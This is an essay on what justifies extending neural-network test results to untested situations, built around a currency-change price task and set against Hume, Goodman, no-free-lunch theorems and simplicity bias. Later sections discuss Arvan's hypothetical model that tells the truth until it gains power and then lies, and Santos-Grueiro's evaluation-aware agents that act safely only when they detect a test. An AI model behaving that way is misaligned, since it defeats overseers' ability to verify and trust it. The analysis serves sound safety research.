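# What justifies expecting tested generalisations of trained neural networks to hold in new situations

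## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers set by an automatic procedure called training. Developers then test the network on examples with known answers. If it does well, people usually conclude that it would also do well in situations nobody tried. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about such inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Neural networks give this problem an unusual form, because a person with a copy of the network can read every number in it and still not know why it behaves as it does.

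### Trained networks, held-out tests and opacity

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as an algorithm adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes. Using the network after training is called inference and doesn't change the weights.

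The designers' choice of layers and connections determines only a family of possible networks. The weight values pick out one member of that family, a particular mathematical function from inputs to outputs (Stein and Raidl 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. The surrounding software uses these probabilities to draw one fragment at a time, which is called sampling.

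Good results on the training examples are weak evidence about anything else. A large network trained on pure noise will fit the noise beautifully and then fail on new samples, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out. Developers therefore set some of their examples aside before training and use them only at the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. The examples set aside make up a held-out test. For a network $f$ and $n$ test items, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, the test error is

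$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the test error is simply the fraction of wrong answers. The discipline is strict. A developer who looks at the test items while still choosing between networks will tend to get a flattering score.

A held-out test checks a network's outputs without examining how it produces them, even though the network's internals are often open to inspection. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Philosophers still call such networks opaque, a term that the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced for computer simulations. In the definition that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes, a process is opaque relative to a person at a time if that person, given their nature,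 cannot know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The philosopher Kathleen Creel later distinguished three things that a person might know about a program, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code realises it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. An engineer who downloads a network can have the code and a complete record of the run, but lacks knowledge of how the whole works, including what rule, if any, its billions of multiplications together implement.

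Humphreys's definition is demanding because it concerns what a person *cannot* know. Questions about testing need only a weaker sense, in which a network is opaque if people can read its weights but do not understand how it produces its behaviour. Interpretability researchers may remove this opacity piece by piece, but the training records will not remove it for them. Stein and Raidl distinguish ignorance of the patterns that the finished function encodes ("prediction opacity") from ignorance of how training arrived at them ("learning opacity"). They observe that even designers with full access to the learning process face learning opacity, and they trace it to the dynamics of training. For instance, small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later.

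### A question about prices

The running example is a small task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, instructed a language model called Alpaca to reply "Yes" if a dollar amount lay between two bounds and "No" otherwise. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the correct reply to 3.50 is "Yes" and to 9.50 is "No". Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reworded the instruction as a question about what an item costs, put a dollar sign before each of the three numbers, and gave the question to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also prepared a version with lira signs instead.

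Suppose the testers had used only dollars and nearly all the model's answers had been correct. They would then have a tested generalisation, a general claim about one trained network's behaviour that its test results have confirmed. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as the claim that the model would have answered correctly had the prices been in lira. The tested generalisation is useful largely to the extent that it supports counterfactuals.

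The same test result can be used as evidence for both narrow and broad claims. The narrowest claim is about how the network will do on the next question drawn up in the same way as the tested ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three statistical conditions under which a test error is a fair estimate of the error to expect on further inputs from the same source: the test items must be independent of the network, they must be drawn independently from a single unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them. Using this result doesn't require knowing how the network works or having a theory of laws.

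Prompts in lira come from a different source than the tested prompts in dollars. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in the test and the mix the network receives later. Grote and colleagues state plainly that standard learning theory gives no guarantee in that case. Yet the change looks trivial. Whether 3.50 lies between 1.30 and 8.55 doesn't depend on the currency, and most people would expect a model that can do the task in dollars to do it in lira. The lira prompt is a nearby situation, meaning an untested one that differs little from those tested.

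Someone might also cite the price test to support letting the model run a shop's purchasing for a month, though few people would rely on that test alone. Running the purchasing differs from the test in almost every respect. Freiesleben and Zezulka insist that such broader conclusions need additional assumptions about what the test measures and how it relates to the intended use, and that these assumptions need their own evidence.

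What justifies extending test results to new situations is most puzzling when those situations are nearby, so the rest of this report focuses on them. People constantly rely on claims about nearby situations, often without noticing, because the mix of inputs is hardly ever exactly the same from one week to the next. Statistics does not justify these claims, but rejecting them all would make testing nearly useless.

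It is not obvious who decides how different two situations are, and so which ones count as "nearby". Wu and colleagues kept the gap between the two bounds to between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors outside that range. A question with a one-dollar gap has the same wording and currency as the tested questions, so a human reader would consider it very close to them, but for Alpaca it was apparently not so close. Huang and colleagues measure difference by the task, counting a change as irrelevant if it doesn't affect the procedure that should be used to answer the question. They prefer this to a comparison with the training data, partly because outsiders often have no access to that data and partly because nobody knows which of its features the network uses. This is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it assumes that the procedure that *should* be used has some bearing on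 the one the network does use. Philosophers of knowledge have run into the same difficulty. Grote and colleagues report a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that a belief-forming process need be reliable only over a "local range" of circumstances, which a measure of similarity picks out. The proposal is attractive, but that measure still has to be found.

### Hume's problem, and why some patterns extend further than others

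David Hume published the argument behind this question in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do so too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. It seems to need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's case against any argument for that principle as a dilemma. A purely logical argument can establish only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf is poisonous. An argument from experience would assume that experience is a guide to new cases, which is the point at issue. Hume concluded that people form such expectations through custom or habit, but he did not advise them to stop.

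The question about lira does not require an answer to Hume's problem of induction, which no amount of work on neural networks will provide. Granted that people may extend some patterns beyond the cases they have observed, the question is whether the model's success with dollar prices is one of those patterns. Many patterns do not extend. Suppose, for example, that everyone in a room is seated. That generalisation is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* calls it "just too accidental" to be a law and contrasts it with Einstein's principle that no signal travels faster than light.

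Philosophers distinguish lawlike generalisations from accidental ones, and counterfactuals show the difference. Marc Lange's example of a lawlike generalisation is that copper conducts heat. This holds as a matter of natural law, so if a certain handle had been made of copper, it would have conducted heat. "All the coins in my pocket are silver" is accidental. Even if it is true, it does not follow that a copper penny would have been silver if it had been in the pocket. Nelson Goodman also tied the distinction to evidence. A few samples of copper that conduct heat are a reason to expect the same of the next sample, but a few silver coins from a pocket are hardly a reason to expect that whatever somebody drops in next will be silver. A property or pattern that people may reasonably extend from observed to unobserved cases is called projectible.

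A generalisation about one trained network is not a law of nature on the scale of Einstein's principle, but it can still be more like the generalisation about copper or more like the one about the pocket. Grote and colleagues recall an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. "It labels wolves correctly" could be true of every photograph in a collection where the wolves stand on snow, but we couldn't use it to predict what the classifier would have done with a wolf on grass. The dollar sign may or may not play a part in the price task similar to that of the snow, and the test score on dollar prompts is the same either way.

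### What is special about networks

A counterfactual about a particular coin or piece of copper is hard to check directly. Nobody can go back and find out what a match would have done if someone had struck it yesterday; they can only strike a similar one. A counterfactual about a network is easier to check, because the network's weights do not change in use and anyone who has them can copy them exactly with almost no effort. Sampling introduces chance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems can give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs, but an engineer can remove this variation by fixing how the software draws each fragment and, if necessary, how the hardware rounds numbers. Anyone can then find out what the network would have produced from a different prompt by entering that prompt. Huang and colleagues did this for a sample of lira prompts, and accuracy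 fell from 96 to 91 per cent.

This weakens Hume's dilemma somewhat. The output of a function with known weights for a given input follows by arithmetic, so denying it is the same sort of mistake as getting a sum wrong. We need experience only to justify the assumption that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. A single counterfactual about an input to a network is therefore better justified than almost any counterfactual about bread or copper.

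There are too many possible prompts to test them all. In the prompts of Huang and colleagues, the amounts run from 0 to 20 with at most two decimal places, the upper bound exceeds the lower, and the item's price equals neither. These limits allow about four billion distinct questions, even with one wording and one currency sign. Other wordings, misspellings, languages and preceding conversations raise the number beyond what any computer could test, and Huang and colleagues accordingly say that behavioural testing usually cannot be comprehensive. A run with lira shows whether a generalisation holds for the lira prompts in that run, but not whether it holds for other lira prompts or for yen. Someone who understood how the network reached its answers might be able to settle all these cases together by showing that the currency sign has no influence on the reply. Because the network is opaque,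 we have only a sample of its behaviour and need a reason to generalise beyond it.

Some situations are also hard to stage as tests. For example, a model might manage real payments, where a mistake would cost someone money. A tester can run a copy on any input they can write down, but nobody can write down in advance exactly what real customers and banks will send, especially when their later messages depend on the model's earlier ones. An engineer could replay the record afterwards and get the same outputs, but that would be too late to serve as a test. An invented version of the situation is a different input, and the network may respond to the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The high-stakes case may look to the tester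 like a nearby situation but differ from every available test in a way that affects what the model does.

So a tested generalisation has to support more counterfactuals than anyone can check, including some that nobody can check in time. Philosophers have two main accounts of how a generalisation could do that. On the Humean account, laws and powers are just patterns in what actually happens. A generalisation supports claims about untried cases if it belongs to the best summary of those patterns, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and coverage. On the causal-powers account, things have powers, which are real properties that produce their behaviour in suitable conditions and are more than patterns of events. A generalisation supports claims about untried cases if it holds because of the thing's powers.

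## What test samples establish and which rules they leave open

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 dollar questions at random and the model answers every one correctly. The model may still fail on some of the questions that the tester didn't draw. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of all such questions, the chance that 1,000 independent draws miss every failure is $(1-p)^{1000}$. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 this chance is about 90 per cent, so a clean run would be no surprise. For a failure rate of 1 in 100 it is about 1 in 23,000. Somewhere between these rates is the one at which a clean run has exactly a 5 per cent chance:

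$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

Statisticians call this value, 0.3 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After $n$ tests with no failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so halving it takes twice as many tests. The 95 per cent describes the method of calculation, which sets the bound too low at most 5 per cent of the time. To calculate the probability that this particular model fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of questions, the tester would also need an opinion, formed before the test, about how often such models fail.

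Whether 0.3 per cent is reassuring depends on the use. By the same equation, a model with exactly that failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 questions. A business that asked it a million questions a day would get about 3,000 wrong answers daily.

The calculation requires the same conditions as any fair estimate of test error, including independent draws, and draws are independent less often than they seem to be. If the tester wrote 100 wordings and filled each with ten sets of numbers, and the model always gets a wording entirely right or entirely wrong, then the 1,000 questions count as only 100 tests and the bound on the error rate rises to about 3 per cent. The bound also applies only to the average over the whole mix, which can hide a small group of questions on which the model nearly always fails. If questions with less than a dollar between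 the bounds make up 0.2 per cent of the mix, and the model gets all of them wrong and the rest right, a sample of 1,000 will still contain no errors about one time in seven.

Within these limits the result is strong. It holds for any network, however opaque, and it requires no view about simplicity, laws or causes.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Now let 5 per cent of the questions in use be in lira, which the tester never tried. The dollar sample says nothing about them, so the worst case is that the model fails on every one. The bound for the whole mix is then

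$$0.95 \times 0.003 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.053,$$

or about 5.3 per cent, nearly eighteen times the old figure. More dollar questions barely help. After a million clean ones the bound would still be just over 5 per cent. A sample of lira questions would help a great deal: if 1,000 of those also came out clean, the bound for the mix would drop to about 0.37 per cent. (Here each bound uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, so that both hold together with 95 per cent confidence.)

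Models usually do better than the worst case. The model that Huang and colleagues tested, for example, still got most of its lira prompts right. But a tester who has only the dollar results needs a reason from outside the sample to expect better than the worst case.

In *Projection and Projectability*, David Corfield connects this problem to the philosophy of induction. He observes that if the time and place of each observation count as inputs, all learning involves a distribution shift, since tomorrow's cases always differ from today's in date. People leave most such features out. Someone who predicts running speeds from age, height and weight doesn't think of adding fingerprint patterns. Corfield also imagines a program that reads handwritten digits, where the top left pixel is dark in 80 per cent of the training images but only 20 per cent of the later ones. If the pixel made no difference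 to the classification in training, most people would keep using the program. They would be much less confident if they saw the same figures with meaningless labels, because they could no longer rely on what they already knew about handwriting.

This background knowledge works well for many questions about the world, but it is not enough for a tested network, because the correct answer and the network's reply must be projected separately. People can safely extend the *correct answer* from dollars to lira, but they can't conclude from this that the currency sign has no effect on the *network's reply*. Similarly, a pixel that is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote may still affect the digit program's output.

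Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe the step from test to use as two inductions, one by the machine and one by people. The machine generalises from its training examples, and the held-out test measures how well it does so. People then predict that the conditions in which they will use the model resemble those in which they tested it. The measured success rate will hold in use only if this prediction is correct. Spelda and Stritecky argue that statistical theory cannot justify this prediction, because it assumes that test items and later items come from one distribution, or at least that their order makes no difference. That assumption is already a claim about unobserved cases, so using it to justify the prediction would be circular.

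They turn instead to a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz gives up trying to show that any method will be reliable and looks for one that is optimal, in the sense of doing nearly as well as the best method available. The recipe is to keep a record of how well each of $m$ candidate methods has predicted so far and to predict a weighted average of their predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. After $n$ rounds, the gap between the best candidate's success rate and that of the combined method satisfies

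$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten candidates, the gap is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and under 1 point after 100,000. The result requires no assumption that the future resembles the past, but it gives little assurance to a tester who has only dollar results. If every candidate does badly on lira, the combined method may too. The weights also depend on a record of successes and failures in the new conditions, and the tester wants a justification before any such record exists.

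### Grue and its counterpart in a network

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing a colour word, *grue*. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time $t_0$, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before $t_0$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements disagree about emeralds first examined after $t_0$. Nobody seriously expects those to be blue, and Goodman asked what entitles people to extend "green" and not "grue" to unexamined emeralds.

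The mention of a time in "grue" does not show that it is more complicated than "green", because which word mentions a time depends on the language. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, "green" means grue if observed before $t_0$ and bleen otherwise, so "green" is the word that mentions a time. Scorzato generalises this by showing that a theory with any number of hypotheses can be rewritten as Ξ = 0, where Ξ is a new symbol. By a count of hypotheses, no theory could be simpler. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the situation to a programming language with no built-in multiplication, only the function $17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$. The paper suggests studying how fast the length of descriptions grows with the size of the problem in different languages, and grants that this does not solve the riddle.

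Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have successfully projected it many times. Others have looked for something less dependent on linguistic habit. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. W. V. Quine appealed to evolution, arguing that people find green things alike because noticing them helped their ancestors to survive. Scorzato proposes that a theory must come with a list of the quantities its users can measure directly, and that one should compare the complexity only of formulations that predict the same measurements to the same precision. This blocks the rewriting trick, since nobody can measure Ξ directly with an ordinary margin of error. Scorzato aims to describe which theories scientists accept and why, and doesn't offer the proposal as a guarantee of future success.

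That may be enough for emeralds, but a neural network may follow a rule that people would not find natural. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses images altered slightly to fool a classifier. In a well-known case, a change invisible to humans made a classifier label a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner describes evidence from Ilyas and colleagues that networks respond to features which people cannot perceive but which help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Researchers had first attributed such errors to accidental noise in the training data. Quine's reassurance covers the features that human ancestors needed to notice, and it gives no reason to think that a network generalises from the same ones.

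A network version of grue is easy to build. Let $f$ be the rule that the developers intended, which replies correctly to every price question, and let $T$ be the set of questions that the testers tried. Define

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T,\\ \text{the wrong reply} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A network that computed $g$ would get a perfect score but be useless. If the dollar questions number about four billion, and each has two possible replies, the number of rules that agree with $f$ on 1,000 tested questions is 2 to the power of nearly four billion.

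Random sampling is a good answer to grue wherever testers can draw from the whole population. Here they drew $T$ at random after training had finished, so a network could match $g$ only by an extraordinary coincidence. The bound of 0.3 per cent excludes, with 95 per cent confidence, every rule that gives wrong replies to more than about 12 million of the four billion questions. This rules out nearly all the rivals to $f$ on dollar prices, without the testers having to decide which rules are natural.

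Testing on dollar questions cannot rule out a rule such as "reply correctly if the prices have a dollar sign, and otherwise reply No". This rule differs from $f$ only on questions without a dollar sign, which the tester never drew, so no number of dollar questions could reveal the difference. Similarly, today's samples cannot include emeralds that nobody has yet examined. Goodman's riddle is thus mostly a problem about extending results beyond the tested population, and nearby situations lie just outside that population.

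### No free lunch

A training procedure that is good at finding the right rule might provide the missing reason to trust the networks it produces a little beyond the tests. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, seem to rule this out in advance.

Suppose a task has only eight possible inputs, each with the correct answer Yes or No. A learning algorithm is given the answers to six and must predict the other two, which could be Yes-Yes, Yes-No, No-Yes or No-No. Whatever it predicts, it will get both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one, so its average score is one half. An algorithm that tosses a coin has the same average, and so does one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern it has seen. Wolpert proved versions of this result for much more general tasks and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on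 average.

The average gives equal weight to every possible set of correct answers. Critics soon replied that equal weighting amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, since the six known answers then have no bearing on the two unknown ones. Wolpert answered that anybody who prefers another weighting must justify it, but equal weighting is also an assumption and needs justifying too. A weaker form of the theorem holds without that assumption. For any fixed procedure that predicts from data, there are tasks on which it does badly and another procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency, not dictated by the data alone, to prefer some patterns to others.

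Philosophers of machine learning have replied that this is no reason to regard all algorithms as equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms take two inputs: the data and a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user supplies as an assumption. An algorithm of this kind can be justified relative to the model. For instance, let the user supply a finite set $F$ of candidate rules and let the algorithm pick the one with the fewest errors on $n$ independently drawn examples. On average, its choice will have an error rate that exceeds that of the best rule in $F$ by at most

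$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of rules. With a million rules and 10,000 examples the excess is at most 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the rule with the *most* errors would end up close to the worst rule in $F$. Anyone who has grounds for thinking that $F$ contains a good rule therefore has grounds for preferring the first algorithm, although the theorem does not provide the grounds for choosing $F$.

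The reply is convincing for methods that keep the model and the algorithm apart. It helps less with large neural networks, whose weights can fit almost anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that such networks generalise well even when the conditions of the classical theory don't hold. The candidate rules must therefore be narrowed partly by details of the architecture and training that no user has written down as assumptions.

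### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has used Goodman's riddle to argue that safety testing of language models cannot succeed. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in 2025, presents a popular version of the argument. Arvan's target is alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. He starts from the enormous number of prompts and situations that a model may meet. Researchers can examine only a tiny part of them, and they cannot examine some important ones at all, such as a model really controlling critical infrastructure. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and to lie from then on. Everything observed before that date fits both functions. Because there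 are infinitely many functions of the second sort, Arvan concludes that no research could establish that a model had learned the first.

That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a date still in the future. Arvan extends it to research on the internal workings of models, arguing that this research also relies on a limited set of observations. The longer academic version also draws on a puzzle from Saul Kripke, in which someone has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit both meanings, and Kripke asked whether any other fact about the person rules out "quus".

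Kripke's puzzle matters less here than Goodman's. If a network's weights are fixed, its output for each input can be determined by arithmetic. A philosopher may doubt whether the price model "means" *between* or some deviant relation that agrees with it so far, but the tester wants to know how the model would answer when prices are in lira, and can leave open what it means.

With fixed weights and no clock of its own, a network can change its replies on a given date only if the prompt or the surrounding software somehow conveys that date. A tester can therefore enter a false date and see whether the replies change. This works for simple calendar rules but not for Arvan's harder case, where the trigger is real power, which no test can supply.

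A more general worry is that the argument applies to everything. If a bridge has carried traffic for fifty years, that record fits the hypothesis that it is sound, but it also fits the hypothesis that it will collapse next week. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But confidence in deterrence rests on how people have behaved so far, and infinitely many functions fit that record too. So if the argument shows that nobody can reasonably rely on a tested model, it also rules out reasonably relying on deterrence.

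The comparison with bridges shows that the argument fails as a proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that expectations about language models are as well justified as expectations about bridges. Engineers know what steel does under load and why, and they have seen the same materials in thousands of other structures. Corfield describes this kind of background knowledge, and we lack most of it for an opaque network. Arvan might reasonably say that simple explanations have a good record in physics, whereas a learning algorithm can produce something complicated that nobody intended.

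We can sometimes know that a claim holds in every case without testing every case. No one could test every division a computer chip might have to perform, but a mathematical proof can establish that the chip's design meets its specification, even for untested inputs. Intel turned to this method, called formal verification, after a faulty divider forced a recall in 1994 that cost the company 475 million dollars. Its engineers had a precise specification for the divider and understood its design. Telling the truth has no comparable specification, and few people would claim to understand a large language model the way Intel's engineers understood their circuit.

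Arvan ends the academic version with the bolder claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment. Inferring this from the number of misaligned functions repeats the mistake in Wolpert's average, since it treats functions as equally likely because each fits the data. The number of functions doesn't determine their total probability. Infinitely many alternatives can have a total probability of 1 per cent if the first has half of that, the next a quarter, and so on. The total probability of the misaligned functions depends on which functions training tends to produce.

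### Which rules training tends to produce

Training favours some of the rules that fit the data over others. Neural networks tend to settle on simple functions rather than complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. A function's complexity is commonly measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Mingard and colleagues studied the functions that networks compute when their weights are random, before any training. They found that the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, under suitable measures. When they changed the set-up so that the networks behaved more chaotically, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well, which suggests that the bias helps networks generalise.

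*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a standard way of keeping weights small during training already amounts to a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. A similar preference can appear when a trained model processes its prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, after training them on tasks of graded complexity. It reports that they consistently applied the simplest hypothesis sufficient for the examples in the prompt, even though more complex ones also fit.

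This evidence counts heavily against $g$, the rule that is right on exactly the tested questions, because its shortest description would have to list them. The evidence counts less heavily against a model that tells the truth until some arbitrary date, if nothing in its training gave that date any importance. It is hard to say how much less, because more complex triggers are more numerous, which may partly offset the lower probability of each.

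However, simplicity depends on the language of description, as Goodman's bleen shows, and the current literature still faces this problem. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm* identifies this dependence as the main limitation of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs more weight, because almost any finite set of data can look simple in a suitably chosen programming language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes replacing simplicity with accessibility, an idea it takes from Schurz. A function is accessible to a learner if the learner can easily reach it with the means it has. For an AI system that works through a computer's command line, a function in an installed software library is accessible through one short command, however long the library's own code. On this view, the bias depends on the particular system and its surroundings,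 which seems right. It also means that a human description of a task is not enough to determine which rules will be accessible to a given network.

Even a rule that everyone agrees is simple may be the wrong one. The classifier that took snow as the sign of a wolf had found a simpler rule than any that describes the animal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such cases with the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending someone the labels of all the training examples in as few bits as possible. The message contains a hypothesis $H$ and then whatever the receiver needs in order to correct its errors on the data $D$, so its length is

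$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

A complicated hypothesis makes the first term longer and may make the second shorter. Suppose that snow gives the right label for 95 per cent of the photographs, and that a rule about the animals' bodies is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to state. Correcting the snow rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the snow rule gives the shorter message below roughly 3,500 photographs, and the rule about bodies gives the shorter message above that number. Marty and colleagues predicted that networks would likewise move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grew. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks they trained followed the sequence of solutions that an ideal compressor would choose.

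This is encouraging for large models, which train on enormous amounts of data. But the snow rule loses only because some photographs contradict it. If every wolf in the collection stood on snow, the second term would be zero for both hypotheses, and more photographs of the same kind would not make the network switch. A bias towards simplicity would then favour the snow rule, which fails on grass.

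The bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. In a parity task, a network must determine whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which researchers exploited transformers' extreme preference for simplicity on such tasks to construct noisy data from which the transformers fail to learn. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports an argument that a popular type of network has a bias close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for tabular data.

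The classical theory counts or measures a whole class of candidate rules and proves that a sufficiently limited class generalises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that the newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of an individual rule, and no such proof connects that kind of simplicity with success. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a similar point about Mingard and colleagues' results: identifying a bias is only a starting point for explaining why it succeeds. In the terms of the no-free-lunch debate, these researchers have begun to find out which assumption is built into neural networks, but whether it suits the lira prompts is still an open question. The bias makes a smooth continuation from dollars to lira more likely than a random set of replies, but it also makes some shortcuts more likely.

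### When the network can detect the test

The most troublesome alternatives to the intended rule are those that depend on the test itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises them in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation regime $E$ is a testing procedure that can produce only a finite set $H_E$ of interaction histories, each a sequence of inputs to the model and its responses. A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies the model's behaviour in every possible interaction, including those outside $H_E$. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ gives the probability of each response $a$ after the history $h$ when the model also receives a signal $z$. The model is evaluation-aware if its responses depend on a signal that is correlated with the testing regime. This definition doesn't require self-awareness or intent, so it includes a model that merely replies differently to a prompt format correlated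 with testing.

A hypothesis is verifiable under $E$ if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything that the testers could observe. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- the testers observe behaviour only on the finite set $H_E$;
- the possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal;
- at least two hypotheses agree throughout $H_E$ and diverge elsewhere.

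So no behavioural test within $E$ can tell those two hypotheses apart. We can prove this by writing out the probability of each observable history under both and noting that every factor is the same.

The theorem's last assumption already contains most of its conclusion. If two hypotheses agree on everything testers can observe, testers cannot tell them apart by observation, even if no hypothesis depends on a signal. To this extent, the theorem restates Goodman's point in statistical terms. Santos-Grueiro describes it as illustrative and conditional, and denies that it makes behavioural tests useless or shows that well-behaved models are deceiving anyone. On this view, passing a test narrows the hypotheses about a model to those that predict it would pass.

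The signal affects what further testing can achieve. The earlier model fails whenever less than a dollar separates the bounds, and such questions make up 0.2 per cent of the mix. A thousand random questions would expose this fault about 86 per cent of the time, and 5,000 would almost always expose it. Another model might reply correctly whenever the prompt looks like a test and carelessly otherwise. If every test prompt looks like a test, no number of test questions can expose that fault, so further sampling cannot eliminate this rule from the candidates.

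Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it detects many guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In layouts where the guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024 and 48.381 per cent. The simulation shows how large a difference tests can hide. Santos-Grueiro also built a demonstration language model that switches its replies in this way, and takes it as evidence that simplicity bias doesn't exclude such rules. But Santos-Grueiro wrote the agent's rules by hand and made the language model switch on purpose, so neither example shows how often ordinary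 training produces such rules.

A second result in the same work is more useful to a tester. Let $R$ stand for the regime, test or use, each with probability one half, and let $Z$ be everything that the model can observe. The model's response can depend on the regime only through $Z$. The difference $V$ between its behaviour in tests and in use, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any set of responses, then satisfies

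$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

Here $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between observations and regime, which measures how much the observations reveal about whether a test is under way. If they reveal nothing, behaviour must be the same in tests and in use. Observations that carry under 1 per cent of the information needed to identify the regime with certainty can still allow a difference of 10 percentage points.

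The bound covers lira signs as well as guardrails, since $Z$ includes the whole prompt. Any difference between the inputs in tests and the inputs in use counts as information about the regime, even if it has nothing to do with testing. Evaluation awareness is in this respect a distribution shift to which the network responds. It is worse than the usual kind because a tester who notices the lira problem can write prompts with lira signs, whereas each new test may also carry the signal that it is a test. The remedy is to make tests that the model cannot distinguish from use, but in some cases, such as a month of real payments, nobody can do that safely. The tester then has to judge on grounds other than the test scores whether the network responds to the difference.

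## Generalisations as the best summary of what happens

On the Humean account, "the model answers price questions correctly" supports a claim about lira if it belongs to the best summary of what happens. This summary covers the whole of history, including the future, whereas a summary of only some events would seem to imply nothing about others. Humeans also hold that few generalisations are good enough to belong to the best summary.

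### From particular facts to laws

In 1843 John Stuart Mill proposed that the laws of nature are the few regularities from which people can derive the many others they know. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, note that Mill seems to have had no settled view on why regularities exist. Frank Ramsey held a similar view to Mill's in the 1920s, and in 1973 David Lewis turned it into a theory of what laws are.

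Lewis starts from all the particular facts about the world, which philosophers call the Humean mosaic. The mosaic consists of the basic properties, such as mass and charge, that occur at each point of space and time, and it contains no laws, causes or powers. No fact in it makes any other fact necessary, and any arrangement of the properties is possible.

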